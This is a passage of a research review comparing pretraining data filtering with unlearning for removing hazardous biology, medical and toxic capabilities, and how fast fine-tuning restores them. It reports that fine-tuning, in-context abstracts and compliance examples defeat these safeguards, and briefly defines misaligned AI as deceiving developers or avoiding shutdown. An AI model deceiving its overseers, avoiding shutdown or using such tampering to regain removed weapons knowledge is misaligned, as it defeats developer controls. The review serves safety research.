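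The "students" were language models. Lang and colleagues started with two base models, Llama 3 and Mistral, and applied eight unlearning methods to each. The methods included gradient ascent and RMU, and several were versions of the same method with different ways of protecting other abilities. The researchers saved a copy of the model at four points during each run and had every copy answer questions. They then fitted a neural network that predicts

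P(right) = σ(*f*((θ − β) ⊙ *q*)).

Here θ lists the model's mastery of each concept, β lists how hard the question is on each concept, and *q* is the question's row in the Q-matrix. The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, which sets the entries for concepts the question does not require to zero. The function *f* can only rise as mastery rises, and σ converts its output into a probability.

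When Lang and colleagues averaged the estimated mastery over all the concepts, the correlation with plain accuracy was 0.93. A second diagnostic model gave 0.96. A quicker method, in which GPT-4o judged each model's mastery from about 100 answers, gave 0.66.

#### What the diagnosis adds to accuracy

A correlation of 0.93 means that plain accuracy accounts for about 86% of the variation in average mastery, so average mastery adds little as a single number. But averaging removes the profile of strengths and weaknesses, which was the reason for using cognitive diagnosis.

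Lang and colleagues found that two versions of Llama, put through different unlearning methods, had nearly equal accuracies (56% and 57%) but different profiles. The diagnosis indicated that one had lost mastery mainly in a single area, while the other had lost some in several. The researchers also used the profiles to choose areas for a second round of unlearning, which lowered mastery in those areas and slightly weakened the models' other abilities.

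It is less clear that finding these differences requires a diagnostic model. Every area had at least 1,000 questions, enough to estimate a model's accuracy in each area to within about three percentage points. Lang and colleagues did this for the harmless subjects. Cognitive diagnosis should help most with the hard questions, where a wrong answer could be due to either of two missing concepts. The correlations Lang and colleagues report concern only the averages, so they do not show how much the diagnosed profile differs from a list of accuracies by area.

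There were also only about 66 students, drawn from eight methods, four saved copies per run and two base models, and copies from the same run are closely related. For one of the diagnostic models, the researchers created more students by sampling from the existing answers, but this adds no new patterns of knowledge.

Hidden knowledge is a more serious problem, because the diagnosis treats wrong answers as evidence that a concept is missing. After one version of gradient ascent, Llama's accuracy was 16.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and there were too many questions for this to be chance. The model may have favoured one answer position, or it may have retained enough information to avoid the correct answers. In the second case, the diagnosis would report low mastery of concepts that are still stored in the weights.

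UNCD therefore measures what knowledge a model can demonstrate after unlearning, not how fast it would relearn the rest. It also leaves out prerequisites, which a Q-matrix does not record. Lang and colleagues suggest adding knowledge hierarchies in future work.

### How changes spread through a knowledge graph

If unlearning removed a prerequisite completely, one might expect whatever builds on it to suffer too, as the WMDP paper argued. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied how far changes to one piece of knowledge spread to related ones.

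The researchers had GPT-4o draw graphs of concepts in biology, economics, history and physics. Each graph had broad concepts at the root, subtopics in the middle and specific facts at the leaves. They then changed knowledge at one level and asked questions about that level and the ones connected to it. They compared unlearning with editing, which replaces one fact with another, on 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion weights. The training sets ranged from 1 to 10,000 examples.

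Editing tended to spread too far and alter related facts, while unlearning tended not to spread far enough. In a sample of answers to open questions, unlearning left some of the old knowledge in place in 35% of cases and spread too far in 15%. Editing left some in place in 20% of cases and spread too far in 35%. The paper is inconsistent about where editing spreads most. It gives the higher levels of the graph in the introduction and the lower levels in the results section.

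Changes at the leaves could reach almost perfect accuracy with few examples, but changes at the root had a lower maximum accuracy, however much data the researchers used. Knowledge of history was harder to change than knowledge of the other subjects. A model could also give conflicting answers to closely related questions. For example, it might change its answer about which country Paris is the capital of and still name Paris as the capital of France.

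These results give some reason to doubt that unlearning a basic concept will disable everything that builds on it. The evidence is indirect, because the graph orders concepts from broad to specific rather than by prerequisite. Someone can know the date of a battle without knowing much about the war. The unlearning method also trained the models toward a replacement fact instead of just removing the old one. These models had learned the specific facts before they lost the broad concept, and a filtered model that never learned the concept might have had more trouble learning the facts.

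## Pretraining experiments that filter biology and medicine from text

Filtered models are better than unlearned ones for detecting an effect of prerequisites, but they are rare because each requires pretraining from scratch. Researchers have several times pretrained models on text with biology or medicine removed, usually while trying to keep the neighbouring sciences. Their estimates of the fine-tuning needed to undo the filtering range from 0.1 million to more than 300 million tokens.

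### Biology filtered out of a 6.9-billion-weight model

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models in two stages. The first 500 billion tokens came from ordinary web pages. The last 50 billion were split evenly between web pages and more selective material, mainly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and questions with answers. The researchers chose this mixture partly to raise the unfiltered model's score on WMDP-Bio, so that filtering would have some capability to remove.

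Their two main filters differ only in the second stage. In the first stage, both drop the 8.42% of documents flagged by their blocklist of technical terms. In the second, the strict filter again drops every flagged document (9.36%). The milder filter drops only the flagged documents that a classifier also rejects (4.96%) and replaces them with flagged documents that the classifier approved.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Milder filter |
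|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, questions that are hard to guess | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

Guessing would score about 25% on each test. On the hard-to-guess questions, filtering removed 42% to 50% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. When the models could not compare the answer choices, filtering removed essentially all of that margin. The milder filter's lower score in the first row is a difference of 12 questions out of 868, which could easily be chance.

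The filtered models' remaining margin of nine or ten points may reflect skill at multiple choice more than knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues adjusted the models' internal activity directly, tuning the adjustment on 32 practice questions. This raised the filtered models' scores when the choices were presented together, but not when each answer was scored separately. A model cannot learn much biology from 32 questions, so the adjustment probably helped the models pick out likely answers.

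The researchers also compared filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that trains small add-on weights to redirect a model's internal activity on target text. Before any tampering, circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did, so those scores alone gave no reason to choose filtering, which is more expensive.

### Fine-tuning on papers that contain the answers

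The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models that relied on circuit breaking alone. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 24,453 biomedical papers, including the ones from which experts had written the exam questions. Each run went through the papers twice, which took about 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens and 17 hours on two processors. They did four runs on each model. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one at the end.

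This is strong evidence that filtering outlasts unlearning, but the knowledge gap in the experiment was fairly small. A filtered model needed only 66 to 78 more correct answers on the 868 hard-to-guess questions to match the unfiltered model. A better model would know more biology, so filtering would remove more of its knowledge, but it might also learn faster from the same papers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that their models were weak for their size, that they tested only knowledge related to biological weapons, and that other forms of tampering might work better than theirs.

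Filtering also does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers in the target domain. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at this, but all of the defences failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with abstracts in the prompt.

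This means that the filtered models still had the prerequisites for understanding an abstract. Those prerequisites may not have included much biology, because the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract at hand. The result shows that a filtered model can have a capability without any relearning if someone supplies the missing facts.

### Anthropic's filter

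Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They filtered out harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using a small language model Anthropic had trained to recognize it. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The drop is well outside the margin of error and removes a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point advantage over guessing. Scores on ordinary chemistry and biology questions did not fall significantly.

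Judging documents by content was an imperfect way to find the text that matters. Of the classifiers Chen and colleagues tested, a much larger model was the best at recognizing artificial harmful documents. But when they used it to double-check the small model's decisions, the resulting filter slightly raised the score on the weapons questions instead of lowering it. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones. They did not fine-tune their filtered models, so the experiment does not measure how much training the models would need to relearn what was filtered out.

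### Medicine removed, biology kept

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as a harmless target for filtering that small models can partly learn. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They defined medicine as what a clinician might use, including symptoms, treatments, human physiology, immunology and neurology. They kept text on public health and psychology, and text on biochemistry and genetics that had no medical purpose.

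They filtered single tokens because a filter that removes whole documents must either leave many medical phrases in place or discard a lot of other text. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, and only about half of the tokens in those were medical.

To express how far a filtered model had fallen behind, they calculated a compute slowdown:

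slowdown = (compute used to train the filtered model) / (compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text).

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold when medical tokens were replaced with a blank marker. The slowdown grew with model size for both methods.

In these experiments the amount of training text was proportional to the number of weights, so compute grew with the square of model size, and each slowdown can be converted to a model size. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered 1.8-billion-weight model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million weights. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million weights, which is smaller than any in the series, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending a trend line beyond the data.

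With either kind of filtering, the largest models also scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities stayed about the same, except that token filtering slightly lowered the biology score. On common health questions, the token-filtered models gave factually correct answers at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One attributed botulism to bullying and peer pressure. Another, asked how to tell a cold from Covid, described a cold as a lack of heat, so it had apparently learned the word's everyday meaning but not its medical one.

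In another test, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers separated medical from non-medical text almost as well for filtered models as for unfiltered ones, but for small token-filtered models they were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Such a model can apparently identify medical text as unfamiliar without having learned the distinctions that organize the subject. It would presumably have to learn these before much of the detail.

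#### How long the models took to relearn medicine

The 7,000-fold slowdown was measured before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how quickly a model relearns. To measure relearning, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on PubMed articles until it predicted unseen ones as well as the unfiltered model. For the largest models, relearning took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many when the model had been stopped from learning to predict medical tokens, and 13 times as many when those tokens had been replaced with a blank marker.

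Replacing tokens was therefore about nine times as durable as document filtering, although the two slowdowns differ by a factor of more than 230. The mismatch is clearer with RMU, which left the model with a loss on medical text about three times as high as the most thorough filter did, yet most of that increase disappeared within a couple of training steps. A model's loss before fine-tuning therefore poorly predicts how long relearning will take.

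A model also seems to retain traces of the target domain when it sees that domain only early in pretraining. When Rathi and Radford started filtering 40% of the way through, the slowdown was around ten times smaller than with filtering from the beginning. Such a model starts relearning with some hidden medical knowledge, so how quickly it relearns would be weak evidence about prerequisites.

### Suppressing medicine during pretraining

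Glarou and Jaggi kept Rathi and Radford's target domain and much of their setup, but asked whether the removed text could be used to make relearning harder. They first removed the documents that a classifier rated most medical, which made up 20% of the tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting medical text while it kept learning other subjects.

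The table gives the fine-tuning, in millions of PubMed tokens, that each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on unseen PubMed text.

| Weights | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
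| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

With suppression, relearning took 3 times as much training in the smallest model and 20 times as much in the largest. RMU did better than document filtering here because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model they had already filtered. They used somewhat weaker suppression and heavier token filtering for the largest models, so the bottom row is not exactly comparable with the others.

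These are all small amounts of fine-tuning. Each step used about 41,000 tokens, and the largest model with document filtering alone caught up in two or three steps. With suppression it took about 50 steps, or 2.09 million tokens, which is only 0.01% of the number used in its pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that every method they tested failed within their budget, and that their results may not carry over to larger models or to hazardous subjects.

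### Biology removed from Wikipedia

All filters let some of the target domain through, and Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors makes a filter much less effective. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) try to limit the damage with selective gradient masking, or SGTM. They reserve a small part of each layer of the network for the target domain. Text labelled as target can change only the reserved weights. They switch the reserved part off for some of the text labelled as safe, so the model learns to work without it. After pretraining, they set the reserved weights to zero.

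The method also works on text that the labels miss, because a model that has started using the reserved part for a subject tends to store more of that subject there. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target for removal, and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on fewer than one million tokens of it.

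For a more realistic test, they trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology in several ways. They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until its loss on unseen biology articles matched that of an unfiltered model.

| How the researchers removed biology | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
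| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM was as durable as the broader filter and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects, but it needed about 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same level of general knowledge. Like Glarou and Jaggi, Shilov and colleagues used models too small for exams on dangerous biology, so they measured loss instead.

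### Why the relearning costs differ so much

Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after 0.10 million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had not caught up after 305 million. Both results can be right because the models had to recover different things.

Before fine-tuning, Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model had a loss on PubMed text only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's, so it had little loss to recover. On average, it gave the correct next token 81% (*e*^(−0.21)) as much probability as the unfiltered model did. Much of a medical article is ordinary English, which a model can predict without knowing medicine.

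The comparison also favours the filtered model, because it was fine-tuned on PubMed for two or three steps, enough to pick up some of the style of journal articles. The unfiltered model had learned mainly from educational web pages and got no extra training on PubMed. The filtered model could therefore match the unfiltered model's average by predicting the style better, even if it predicted the medicine worse.

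Glarou and Jaggi found direct evidence that something like this happened. They measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answers to medical questions when it first matched the unfiltered model on PubMed text. The table shows how much higher each document-filtered model's loss on those answers was than the unfiltered model's.

| Weights | Before fine-tuning | When loss on PubMed text had recovered |
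|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 224 million | 1.26 | 1.32 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 1.54 |

The models had not improved on the answers and may have got slightly worse. A gap of 1.54 means the 521-million-weight model gave each token of a correct answer about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it. After 0.12 million tokens, this model had fully recovered by one measure but had not started to recover by the other.

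The choice between exam questions and loss cannot be the whole explanation, because Shilov and colleagues also used loss and their filtered model needed 85 million tokens to recover. One likely reason is that their unfiltered model had already trained on Wikipedia's biology articles and the test used more articles of the same kind, so fine-tuning could not give the filtered model an advantage in style. Those articles came to roughly 140 million tokens, so the filtered model had to train on more than half as much biology as Wikipedia contains. The procedures also differed. Each of Shilov and colleagues' fine-tuning steps used 260,000 biology tokens, so they could not have detected a recovery after 100,000 tokens, and Glarou and Jaggi searched for the fine-tuning settings that worked fastest on each model.

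The filters also differed. O'Brien and colleagues removed a narrow slice of biology, chosen with the help of the papers on which the exam was based. Glarou and Jaggi removed medicine as a whole and tested the models on medical articles in general. Scale may also matter, since O'Brien and colleagues' models were almost seven times as large and were trained on more than 25 times as much text. But models with between 113 million and 1.03 billion weights needed about the same amount of training to relearn what document filtering had removed.

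#### What each measure can show

Loss on held-out text can show that one safeguard lasts longer than another under identical conditions. But a model that returns to its old loss may not have regained the knowledge, so a quick recovery in loss is poor evidence that the model had kept the prerequisites of the target domain.

The probability a model assigns to correct answers measures knowledge more directly and also works for small models. It can detect progress too small to change the model's answer. But it depends on wording, since a model may have learned a fact and still assign a low probability to the exam's phrasing of it.

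Developers want to know whether the model can use particular facts, and exam accuracy comes closest to measuring this. But slow recovery on an exam does not show that prerequisites were missing, because the exam may cover many separate facts.

### What the retained biology implies

O'Brien and colleagues found that a model that had kept general biology did not quickly relearn a missing branch of it, as measured by exam questions, even though the fine-tuning data contained the answers. The simplest prerequisite account predicts the opposite. None of these studies deliberately varied the prerequisites, so the result has several possible explanations.

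One is that the filters removed prerequisites along with the target. O'Brien and colleagues designed their filters to catch nearly everything relevant, even if that meant removing harmless text. On a set of labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of those in the target domain, but only 44% of the documents it flagged belonged there. It includes terms as general as "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells". In another version, the researchers removed a flagged document only if the classifier rated it more likely than not to be in the target domain. That version removed 0.94% of the first-stage documents, about a ninth of what the strict filter removed.

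The extra text seems to have made little difference to what the models knew before fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier's more cautious setting in both stages, the model scored 35.3% on the hard-to-guess questions, almost the same as with the strict filter. When each answer was scored separately, it got 25.7%, close to chance. But if a model already knows almost none of the answers, we cannot tell from the scores whether it has also lost the prerequisites for learning them.

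The studies that filtered medicine did not keep biology intact either. Rathi and Radford counted human physiology as medicine, although students usually learn it before they learn to treat patients. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, document filtering raised the loss on correct answers in biology by 0.44, about a third of the 1.27 increase in medicine. The increase in other subjects was 0.03.

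Shilov and colleagues came closest to varying the neighbouring subjects. Their broader filter removed chemistry and medicine as well as biology, and the model then needed 92 million biology tokens instead of 85 million, an increase of about 8%. If knowing chemistry made biology much easier to learn, the increase should have been larger. Even this increase may have another cause, because the broader filter would also have removed some biology contained in medical and chemical articles. The SGTM result also suggests that neighbouring knowledge helps little, since that model kept more of it and still needed 92 million tokens.

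Two features of the study weaken this evidence against a large effect of prerequisites. Half of the fine-tuning text came from outside biology, which under the study's definition could include the chemistry and medicine that the broader filter had removed. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught the prerequisites along with the target. The study also measured loss, and chemistry might matter more for answering hard biology questions than for predicting encyclopedia text.

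However, some of Glarou and Jaggi's results hint that more damage to biology makes medicine slower to relearn. Applying gradient ascent only to the medical tokens in a document did less damage to biology, and the model relearned medicine faster. In their 521-million-weight model, starting suppression late in pretraining did more damage to biology than starting at the beginning, and the model relearned medicine more slowly. We would expect both results if biology helps a model learn medicine. But these changes also altered how the training suppressed medicine itself, so the damage to biology may have been a side effect with no influence on relearning. RMU is a clear exception. It raised the largest model's loss on biology answers by 1.13, about twice as much as suppression did, and the model still caught up on PubMed text after 0.15 million tokens.

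Another possible explanation for O'Brien and colleagues' result doesn't involve missing prerequisites. They describe WMDP-Bio as a test of factual knowledge, and a model can have all the background for a fact and still not know it. Two passes through 24,453 papers may give a model of this size too little practice on each fact, even if every fact is on its outer fringe. In that case, the amount of training needed to relearn would depend mainly on how many facts the test covers and how often the fine-tuning data repeat them, and neither is part of a prerequisite graph.

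## Pretraining experiments that filter toxic text, and the contrast with biology

If the amount of training a model needs to relearn a capability depends mainly on how many facts it is missing, a capability that needs hardly any facts, such as writing insults, should return quickly. Developers were filtering toxic text, including insults, threats and obscenity, out of pretraining data years before they tried to remove dangerous biology. Several studies suggest that filtering toxic text gives little lasting protection, whereas the biology-filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. These results are hard to compare directly because researchers measured different things.

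### Early filtering of toxic text

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reported that further training on harmless text made models less likely to write toxic text unprompted, but that some prompts could still elicit it. This raised the question of whether a model can ever fully forget toxic text from its pretraining. Filtering avoids this problem by removing the toxic text before pretraining.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) tested such filters on models with 1.5 billion weights. The Perspective API classifier scored each document's toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers removed documents above various thresholds. The strictest filter left only 61% of the corpus.

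The models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text, but they were the worst at recognizing toxicity. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labelled examples before testing recognition, but this fine-tuning did not make up for what the filter had removed. They gave all the models the same fine-tuning, so the result does not show how much more the filtered models would have needed to catch up.

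Strict filtering also lowered the average question-answering score by 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues caution that the smaller amount of training text may have caused this drop. But removing the least toxic 8% of the corpus raised the score by 1.7%, so the amount of text cannot be the whole explanation.

### Adding toxic text to clean data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text to a clean corpus instead of filtering it out. The clean text was C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic text came from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, keeping the amount of C4 constant and raising the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The training sets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version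 twice, with different random seeds.

The models then continued 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets, and Perspective API scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, the model trained on C4 alone scored 41.4 and the model whose data included 10% 4chan scored 49.5. On prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, the scores were 31.2 and 46.1. Leaving out 4chan therefore lowered toxicity by only about a sixth on the first test and a third on the second. In biology, by contrast, filtering removed essentially all of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when each answer was scored separately.

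Li and colleagues mainly wanted to know how easily a developer could reduce toxicity after pretraining. They used steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text and pushes the activity away from the toxic side while the model writes. Strong steering can also damage the model's ordinary writing, raising its loss on web text.

| Pretraining data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on web text |
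|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan data was less toxic on both tests, at almost the same loss. The advantage was less consistent with heavier steering. At a loss of about 2.85 to 2.88, the model trained on 4chan data scored less than half as high as the model without it on ToxiGen, but slightly higher on RealToxicityPrompts. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again.

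Li and colleagues explain the benefit by how a network stores rarely seen features. If *v*ᵢ is the direction for feature *i*, with length 1, they define its entanglement as

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other features *j*.

A value near 1 means that a developer who pushes the activity along one feature's direction also changes another feature. Some entanglement is unavoidable when a network has more features than dimensions. The small network they studied had 12 features in 4 dimensions, so the largest value had to be at least √(8/44), or about 0.43. A feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and became less so as they added examples of it.

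Ordinary fine-tuning methods gave mixed support. With direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, the ToxiGen score was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the model pretrained with 10% 4chan data. With supervised fine-tuning on good answers, the scores were 39.3 and 37.6. These experiments show that filtering can make toxicity harder to correct, but none of them trained a filtered model on toxic text afterwards, so they don't measure how quickly it would relearn toxicity.

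### Training only on safe text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of it. They then trained the models to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, and measured how many harmful requests they complied with.

| Pretraining data | Compliance after fine-tuning on mathematics |
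|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Riskier text added in rewritten form, with warnings and context | 33.6% |
| Examples of refusals also added | 25.1% |
| Lessons on why certain behaviour is harmful also added | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it, and conclude that "Safety is not about censorship." The lower rows are weaker support for this view, because the added text both exposed the model to harmful subjects and taught it safe behaviour directly.

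The fine-tuning data contained no harmful answers, so the models could not have learned to comply from examples. Fine-tuning on mathematics probably weakened their refusals instead, making them more likely to comply. This is closer to recovering knowledge that unlearning had hidden than to relearning something a filter had removed.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, found a similar drawback to filtering. The team trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, adding the rewritten text and refusals to the safe text from the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. When the models generated text in the ordinary way, the one trained only on safe text was the least safe straight after pretraining. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the safest was the one that first saw the added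 material at around 20%. The models also differed in how much of this material they saw, but seeing more did not consistently make them safer.

### Fine-tuning a model filtered for harmful text

O'Brien and colleagues came closest to comparing toxicity with biology. In a side experiment, they used two of Maini and colleagues' models, only one of which was pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both models for 1,218 steps (five passes through 3,900 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers) and tested them on 250 other requests.

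The filtered model was only slightly more resistant on average, but it was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance, which require no training. Circuit breaking worked on these models, although in the biology experiments it had failed long before filtering did. O'Brien and colleagues caution that the models were small and larger ones might behave differently.

The filter targeted toxic text, but this test measured compliance with harmful requests and did not score the answers for toxicity. Grades also depended on how correct and specific each answer was, so a model could score badly because it tended to refuse or because it lacked the knowledge. Unlike the biology models, both models had already learned to refuse during safety training, so the fine-tuning had to undo that training as well as any effect of the filter.

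The published results for toxicity and biology therefore can't be compared directly. For biology, O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a filtered model could regain an unfiltered model's exam accuracy. An equivalent test for toxicity would fine-tune a filtered model on toxic text and count the tokens it needs to become as toxic as an unfiltered one, but none of these studies ran one. Toxicity would plausibly return much faster than biology, but the size of the difference is unknown.

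### Filtering text about misaligned AI

A more recent filtering experiment used larger models and targeted a different propensity, misalignment. A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. Web text contains many descriptions of such systems, from research papers to science fiction, and a model might learn from them how an AI is expected to behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by filtering out most text about AI.

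They used the same unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues had used for biology. Their filter flagged 9.30% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining, slightly more than the biology filter. The two projects are therefore unusually similar in scale, though they used different tests.

Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 scenarios in which an AI chooses between an aligned and a misaligned action. Filtering lowered the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 31% on questions based on articles and blog posts, and from 40% to 22% on questions based on textbooks. Adding invented documents about AI systems that behave well, which made up about 1% of the training data, lowered the shares more, to 9% and 6%, without any filtering.

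#### What lasted after further training

The models then went through about 4 billion tokens of training on conversations, followed by preference training. The effects of pretraining became smaller but did not disappear. However, the small extra benefit of using filtering alongside the invented documents largely vanished.

Next, they fine-tuned the models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the rates of misaligned choices stayed about the same. The biology experiment used less than half as many tokens, but nothing in this data encouraged misaligned behaviour. A fairer comparison is O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning on Wikipedia, after which the filtered models also showed no recovery in biology.

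The results were different when the fine-tuning data contained bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. Training on such narrow data can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. All the models showed this effect, and neither filtering nor the invented documents protected against it consistently.

Tice and colleagues did not report how many steps each model took to reach a given level, so filtering may have slowed the change without preventing it. The fine-tuning also made the unfiltered model more misaligned than before, so it did more than restore what the filter had removed. Still, a change in behaviour that survived 728 million tokens of unrelated training did not consistently protect against training on harmful examples.

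### Four explanations of the contrast

#### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien et al. suggest that filtering works well against knowledge but poorly against propensities. Knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training text, so a filter can remove most of its sources. O'Brien et al. agree with Maini et al. and Li et al. that a model may need to have seen harmful behaviour to avoid it, but think this applies only to propensities.

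Longpre and colleagues' results partly fit this distinction. Recognizing toxic text requires some knowledge, for example of slurs and stereotypes, and models pretrained on filtered text were worse at it even after fine-tuning. But the researchers did not test whether the reduction in toxic writing also persisted through fine-tuning, so the comparison is incomplete.

Tice and colleagues' results complicate the distinction, because their filter did change a propensity, and the change survived unrelated fine-tuning. The claim that propensities return quickly would have to be limited to cases where the fine-tuning data encourage them. The distinction also does not explain why propensities would return faster than knowledge. Many dangerous capabilities combine the two, since a useful answer to a harmful request takes both willingness and knowledge.

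#### Prerequisites in the retained data

Someone who can write ordinary English and understands what offends people has most of what they need to write an insult. A model can learn both from novels, news and history, even after a filter has removed the most toxic text. Longpre and colleagues found that books were the most toxic source they examined but also had some of the best writing. In knowledge space theory, toxic writing would be on the outer fringe of nearly any fluent model.

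Li and colleagues' clean model had kept much of its understanding of toxic text. When they trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the models' internal activity, the classifiers were on average only about one percentage point more accurate for a model trained on 25% 4chan data than for the clean model. But the clean model also wrote a lot of toxic text before any fine-tuning. If the filter never removed the capability, its rapid return would not be evidence about prerequisites.

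This explanation fits the slow relearning of biology only if the biology filters also removed some of the prerequisites, and the published experiments do not establish that they did.

#### The number of separate facts

Biology may have been slow to relearn because the exam covers many separate facts, whereas compliance is a single behavior that applies to nearly every request.

This would be important because the fine-tuning data differed. O'Brien and colleagues' models saw about 19,500 demonstrations of the same behaviour (five passes through 3,900 examples), whereas the biology models may have seen a particular fact only twice.

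Evidence also suggests that behaviour generalises more easily than facts. The 250 requests in the compliance test were not in the fine-tuning data, and emergent misalignment generalises even further, from medical advice to unrelated subjects. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the randomly assigned birth years of some invented people, it could not work out the birth years of the rest. Of the four explanations, this one accounts most directly for slow relearning in a model that has kept the background knowledge. But no published experiment has varied the number of missing facts while keeping everything else the same.

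#### Tokens seen in other contexts

Rathi and Radford point out that a model filtered for toxicity has still seen the tokens that make up toxic text in other contexts. A model trained on data with medical tokens removed has rarely seen those tokens at all. This could make medicine slower to relearn, because the model would have to learn what the terms mean before learning facts about them.

Rathi and Radford proposed this to explain a result about refusals. They took models pretrained on data filtered for medical content and trained them to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on data with medical tokens replaced by a blank marker refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. It seems to have learned to refuse questions containing unfamiliar tokens. After document filtering, which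 leaves many medical tokens in place, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

Applying the idea to relearning goes beyond their claim, but it is consistent with their finding that medicine took much longer to relearn after they replaced medical tokens than after they filtered documents. But replacing tokens also removed more medical facts, so the unfamiliar vocabulary may not have caused the difference. Vocabulary is also partly a prerequisite, so this explanation overlaps with the previous one about retained data.

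### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict different results in cases that nobody has tested. Suppose a filter removed a single fact about a harmless virus, and the model still knew every term needed to state it. If the model relearned the fact after a few examples, that would show that knowledge is not always slow to relearn. If relearning then took longer as the filter removed more unrelated facts of the same kind, with each fact repeated equally often in the fine-tuning data, the slowdown would be due to the number of facts.

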